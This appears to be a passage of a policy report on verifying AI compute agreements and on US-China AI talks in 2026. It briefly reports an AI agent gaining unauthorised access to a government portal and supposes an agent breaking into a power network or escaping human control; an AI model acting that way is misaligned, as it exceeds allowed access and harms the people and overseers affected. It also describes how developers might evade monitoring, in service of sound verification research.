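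These figures also hold only if the inspector recognises every false record. That is difficult because rerunning an AI calculation does not always give exactly the same result. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the inspector has to accept small differences. If each check of a false record exposed it only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95 per cent.

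Sampling more jobs from the records cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, because its jobs are not in those records.

### Network taps, power sensors and chip security

Sampling works only if the records are complete, so researchers want independent evidence of what a data centre did. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the data passing in and out and send only those to the inspector. The inspector could later choose some hashes and require the developer to produce the matching data at a secure facility.

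Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, would give the developer its own copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the developer could confirm that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Their design is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building. It does not directly show what the chips inside are doing, and it relies on inspectors guarding the site so that all traffic passes through the device. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a system that combines network monitoring with re-running sampled jobs, which owners could add to existing data centres. The system keeps zero-knowledge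 proofs, which prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, as a fallback until they mature.

Power sensors have produced the most encouraging experimental results. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for red-teaming, in which researchers try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did some of this for power measurements. They recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and could separate training from everything else with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. For three of the four, a strengthened detector caught at least 99 per cent of cases.

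In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a detector on a task closer to an inspector's real one. He gave it only recordings of permitted work to learn from and had it flag anything different, so nobody needed to predict how a developer might cheat. It caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

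That false-alarm rate is low for one chip but not for a data centre. With 100,000 chips, it would mean:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but inspectors would still need to confirm alarms with a second method or watch only a sample of chips. The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights on a single chip, whereas frontier models are thousands of times larger and run on many chips at once.

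An inspector may not get close enough to attach a sensor to a chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) therefore models what a power meter for a whole facility could detect. Training is still detectable at that level, but less easily than at the chip.

Both experiments distinguish training from other work, but this distinction has become less useful because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

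Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, while using one to answer questions requires much less data exchange. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which slower links between chips affected the two kinds of work differently. Amodo has built a prototype that limits the links between trays of chips.

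Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence. A chip can block unapproved software or produce a signed statement of what it ran. Some chips already have such features to protect against hackers. Baker and colleagues warn that using them to verify an agreement poses much harder security problems, and that owners might have to replace chips whose features were not secure enough. The American and Chinese governments would also have little reason to trust features designed by the other country's chip companies.

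### Evidence from employees

A frontier training run involves a large staff, any of whom might report a breach. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification. They consider the first two relatively simple because these need no new technology and have precedents in other fields.

How well they work depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

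- if 200 people know: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent
- if 20 people know: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

A developer would choose its most trusted staff for secret work, so the true figures could be lower. Employees of a private company might also fear a lawsuit, and those working on a secret government project could face prison. A whistleblower programme between rival states would need to protect people from their own government, which is difficult for an outside body to promise.

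Interviews are similarly weak, since they reveal little if everyone can keep to the same story. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but a government may be unable to share the evidence without endangering its sources.

### How much a rival can safely see

More inspectors and sensors would raise the chance of detecting a violation, but they would also reveal more about the developer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring side a large military advantage. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, there is no agreement, even when both would benefit from one.

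In the payoff table for two AI companies, each company gets 3 if both keep the limit and 2 if both break it, so the agreement is worth 1 to each. If inspections leaked secrets worth 0.4 from each company, each would still gain 0.6. If the secrets were worth 1.5, both would do better without an agreement, even if inspectors caught every breach.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspections. Verifying limits on aircraft would have required inspecting factories and bases. The British government resisted such inspections, partly because they would reveal how poorly supplied its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI company might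 likewise resist an inspection that would show investors it was falling behind.

In the 1960s, satellites became good enough to count missile silos. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore sign a strategic arms agreement without inspecting each other's bases, which they did in May 1972 at the same summit as the docking agreement.

Smaller, mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the American government proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. At one Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

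A developer that refuses an inspection is not necessarily cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s mainly because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had. An AI agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, but developers with valuable secrets would then be less willing to sign.

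The Apollo–Soyuz docking ring largely avoided this conflict. American engineers could measure it, heat it, freeze it and join it to their own without learning anything useful about Soviet missiles. The secrets were in the surrounding institutes and among the staff, and the Soviet ministry could keep both apart from the project.

An inspector would want to examine an AI model's weights and training code, which its developer needs to keep secret. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the training code could help a rival build a better one. Separate buildings and staff cannot solve that problem, so researchers are looking for an equivalent of the missile sensor, which would reveal only whether a model complied.

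### The problem of dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies and found that two properties strongly affect the chances of an agreement: how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second matters because inspectors of a widely used technology learn about much besides what they came to check.

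A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so governments need intrusive inspections to tell the difference. They can usually accept these inspections because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. Military and civilian uses of drones and cyber weapons are also hard to tell apart, but inspecting them would reveal much more about the rest of a country's military and economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found almost no agreements in it.

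The United States and the Soviet Union found it easy to agree on docking when the aim was to make two ships fit, but very hard when the aim was to limit what a ship could do. The docking ring used in 1975 had one narrow purpose, and neither government was trying to limit it. In 1978 and 1979 the two governments negotiated over a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and the talks stalled. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals. It feared an attack disguised as a peaceful docking, and thought the inspections that might settle such doubts would reveal too much.

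Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. An inspector who learned how one system worked might learn about many others.

This argument is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a general limit on capability. If the limit applies to every model above a certain level, the inspector does not have to know whether a model is for military or civilian use. Checking only the largest training runs would also leave most uses of AI alone. Neither change removes the risk of exposing secrets, because developers have the most to hide in their largest runs. The forecast for AI is also based on a pattern in older technologies, few of which an inspector could have examined with a sealed computer.

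Vaynman and Volpe suggest governing behaviour instead, for example by agreeing not to carry out certain attacks. Governments could then watch for the effects of an action without inspecting the technology, but they could respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for a cyberattack on a company, but it would be little use against a system that had already escaped human control.

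### The case for optimism and its limits

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. The main proposal in the 2025 survey is a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. A developer would send encrypted weights and records there, and agreed software would check them and, like the missile sensor, release only the result.

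Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies. They still judge that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not in 2025. Governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, or to exchange knowledge of AI risks if the sender accepts that the other side might misuse it.

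The field is also growing. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November, Shih, Song and colleagues argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could make more cooperation possible between the two countries.

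Sceptics may still doubt that the tools will arrive in time. Five years of serious effort from July 2025 would end in 2030, while OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing limits that might need revising every few months. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Hidden data centres remain the hardest problem, and the smuggling figures suggest that large numbers of chips can go missing from official records.

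Even perfect checks would verify only compliance with the written rule. A developer could provably stay under a compute limit and still train a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in because AI safety is too poorly understood to discuss a better rule in detail. It also assumes substantial political will. In a later book, Vaynman argues that adversaries' willingness to accept monitoring often depends on political change at home, such as a new leader, so good tools may go unused for years.

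The optimists make a strong case that compliance can be checked at large, declared data centres, where several imperfect methods could support one another. The sceptics are more convincing about secret sites and stolen model weights. An agreement made soon would have to rely mainly on chip counts, visits and information from employees, so it would be safer if a small undetected breach could not decide the race.

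Two American companies could start checking each other's compliance sooner than two governments could. They could hire an auditor whom both trusted, give it access to their records and staff, and sue if it leaked what it learned. Coe and Vaynman regard such a third party as one of the best ways to ease the conflict between transparency and security, provided that both sides believe it is impartial and that neither can spy through it. Those conditions are much harder to meet between governments. The CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that inspectors could be used for spying.

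## Government talks between the United States and China on AI

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Very little about the dialogue or the channel is public. The two governments have not agreed to limit AI, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet.

### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on Chinese industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

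The two presidents did reach one specific understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, so the statement required little of them. It included no way to verify compliance, and it did not cover the earlier steps in which software might detect an apparent attack or recommend a response.

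Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Liu (2026) observed in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* that Washington emphasized deals in its account of the summit, while Beijing promoted the doctrine of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the visit almost unfruitful for science and technology.

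The first talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said officials held them during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese-language site 华侨网, relaying Reuters, had named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the American lead.

Including AI in the trade talks brought it before senior officials at a regular meeting, but also tied it to tariffs. In 1971, Kissinger had told Low to stick to space, which kept the docking separate from the American and Soviet governments' other disputes.

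### Two texts of one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list of results appeared a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the State Council also published it. AI was the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

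*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions together, and they differ in a few words:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
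| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its own list.

The different names would matter if the two sides had to decide what the channel covers. Taken literally, "SI incident" could exclude an accident involving an ordinary coding agent. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers avoided this kind of problem by signing one bilingual document and having both sides check the translation.

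Both governments used the word "incidents" without defining it, and neither published anything about tests, limits or inspections. Xi had pressed for safeguards at the summit and Trump had resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### What happened in November

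On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, suggested that the reporter ask the department in charge, 华尔街见闻 reported.

Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue.

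The talks were still pending a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it "always" under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account mentions neither the Dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the summit, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety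 Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The next day Bessent announced a more definite result on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be covered by the first statement but probably not the second. Xiong's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

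BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Xiong's account nor Bessent's reported remarks support the claim.

It is therefore unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange separately or treated the Shenzhen summit as enough. The trade side of the September agreement is better documented. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to hold its first meeting soon, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

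### What an incident channel would need

The best precedent for the channel is the hotline that the American and Soviet governments agreed in June 1963 to set up. The agreement's annex specified a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side supplied the other with teleprinters for its own alphabet. The hotline was working by the end of August.

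An AI channel could use ordinary secure telephones, but deciding when to call is harder. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. American officials might see no reason to tell Beijing about an intrusion in Australia, but a Chinese company might have been about to release an agent with the same weakness. A rule that covered only incidents affecting the other country would miss cases like this, but if the rule covered every serious failure, each government would have to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures at its own companies.

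The governments would also depend on the companies for information. NASA, a government agency, ran the Apollo flights itself, whereas OpenAI or Alibaba would usually learn of an incident before any official did and might wait for legal advice before reporting it.

Alerts would be most useful when an accident looked like an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would probably suspect American intelligence. A quick warning identifying the agent and the time of its escape might stop them from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the break-in could send the same warning. To be believed, the sender would have to supply evidence that the receiver could compare with its own records, as NASA compared Bushuyev's account of the Soyuz 11 accident with the ship's measurements.

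A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a phone call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Regular test messages would help build that habit and show whether the other side was answering.

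### The AI talks compared with the 1972 agreement

When Nixon and Kosygin signed the space agreement in May 1972, engineers had already drawn the docking ring and the two sides had agreed on how to manage the project. In 2026, the American and Chinese leaders approved a dialogue on AI before their officials had worked out its content.

| | Docking agreement, 1972 | AI agreement, as published by early December 2026 |
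|---|---|---|
| Project | One docking in orbit | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Date | A flight in 1975, with joint tests before it | One exchange by or in November 2026, and no opening date for the channel |
| People in charge | Two technical directors, Lunney and Bushuyev | Bessent on the American side, and no technical directors |
| Money | Each side paid for its own share, which cost NASA $214 million | No budget |
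| Contact between engineers | Joint Working Groups, later with calls every two weeks | No arrangement |
| Text | Jointly signed documents in both languages | Two separate national lists |

Both presidents are paying attention to the AI talks, and they had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. Nixon met his Soviet counterparts much less often. The American treasury secretary also wants the talks to produce results. But a treasury secretary cannot decide how to score a test for dangerous AI abilities, and neither government has named anyone who could.

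A technical working group would fill most of the gaps in the table. In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The aims Bessent set out in November amount to an agenda for such a group, since specialists would have to compare how each country tests models before release and decide what an alert should contain. The governments have set up a working group for agriculture, but none for AI is announced in the September texts or the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

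The missing deadline matters more than the lack of a budget, because an incident channel needs a few dozen staff at most and exchanging test methods costs little. When a docking ring was late in the Apollo–Soyuz project, the other side's engineers had nothing to test, but a three-month delay in the AI Dialogue has no visible effect.

### What rivals could work on safely

A working group would also need a subject that both governments considered safe to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical AI safety for four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, strengthen the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a fault in shared software. They argue that these risks vary greatly by area, so a government could cooperate in some areas of AI safety and not others.

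They judge that methods for verifying agreements and shared protocols are suitable areas for cooperation, and that cooperating on evaluations for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers is much riskier. Verification is especially suitable because both sides would have to trust the method anyway, and each would find it easier to trust a method it had helped design.

The same criteria can sort some possible tasks for an American–Chinese working group. The judgements in this table apply the four risks and are not findings of Bucknall and colleagues:

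| Possible joint task | Main risk | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for incident alerts | Very little | Good |
| Methods for checking how a data centre uses its chips | Exposing weak points in security | Good, if each side builds its own equipment |
| General methods for testing agents | Helping a rival improve its agents | Fair |
| Details of new jailbreaks | Use by the receiving government's hackers | Fair, once the developer has fixed the fault |
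| Tests for help with biological weapons | Leaking knowledge about weapons | Poor |
| Running the rival's test software on an unreleased model | Theft or sabotage | Very poor |

The safest tasks also reveal the least about what a rival's best model can do. A common alert format would be useful, but American officials could not use it to learn whether a Chinese laboratory was close to a dangerous capability.

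Researchers have been meeting without waiting for their governments. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss the dangers of AI and sign joint statements. These scientists have no authority to commit a laboratory or a ministry to anything, whereas Syromyatnikov and White had the authority to change the design of the docking ring for Apollo–Soyuz.

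### Shared tests and the objections to them

Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices falls in the middle of that table. Each side could begin by explaining how it tests models. Both could then run the same tests on the same openly published model and compare results, as the international network of safety institutes did without China in 2024 and 2025. Neither side would need to let the other examine one of its own models until after that step.

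The first objection is that the exchange would be uneven. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so American officials can already download and test them without asking. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models closed and do not offer their services in China. If the two governments agreed to test each other's models, China would therefore gain more, so American officials would have less reason to agree.

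Rivals can also use test results against each other to win customers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported that they were weaker and easier to hijack than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well have been correct, but a Chinese developer who remembers them will hesitate to help American testers.

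A developer who knows the test can also train a model to pass it. The two sides could share the method and keep the questions secret, but then neither could be sure that the other's questions were hard enough.

Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, even if they produced no agreement. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials, who have presumably seen it, a reason to say little in the talks.

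### The obstacles as each government describes them

The American government restricts exports of advanced chips to protect its lead, and Bessent has defended that lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. According to AsiaOne, the new limits cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built up their own suppliers.

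American officials also accuse China of stealing American AI. A White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The Chinese government's main complaint is that it is being excluded. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in November, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and called AI the common wealth of humanity, according to 中国新闻网. China is also building its own AI partnerships, which 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, joined in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Commentators in China wrote that Washington had asked for talks because it feared falling behind, and that more curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

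China also uses export controls. In October 2025 it announced case-by-case reviews of exports of rare earths for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. It suspended these rules a few weeks later in a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027.

Each government has suspected that warnings about AI are a trick to help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state media accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage. Amodei had made that accusation easier to believe by calling both for cooperation with China and for preventing it from becoming the dominant AI power.

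The two accusations cannot both be right about the same limit, because no limit can leave each country further behind the other. But different limits could favour different countries. A cap on computing power would constrain the United States more, since it has more advanced chips, while a freeze at today's level of capability would leave China permanently behind. Each side can therefore find a proposal that fits its fears, and the Dialogue would be a sensible place to discuss which limits would be neutral.

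### Whether distrust will defeat the talks

A Fudan University (2026) commentary published after the Beijing summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Bessent is optimistic about a narrower goal, and told CNBC that competition had "nothing to do with" keeping a human involved in major military operations. He has a point, because neither country would gain much by letting a machine start a war. A promise to keep a human involved is therefore closer to a coordination problem than a cap on capability is.

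Others expect less. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test the relationship. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that starting with an easier issue could build trust.

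The events of 2026 give each camp some support. The presidents met and discussed AI within days of the new chip controls, so the rivalry has not stopped the contacts. But the two governments agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and by early December they had not publicly settled who would answer an alert or what would count as an incident. By comparison, American and Soviet engineers listed three possible missions in the six months after Low's first visit to Moscow in January 1971.

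Distrust seems more likely to keep the talks vague than to end them, since both presidents have presented them as an achievement and neither has had to give anything up. Setting up an alert channel with named staff and a written threshold would be a modest test of whether they want more than vague talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
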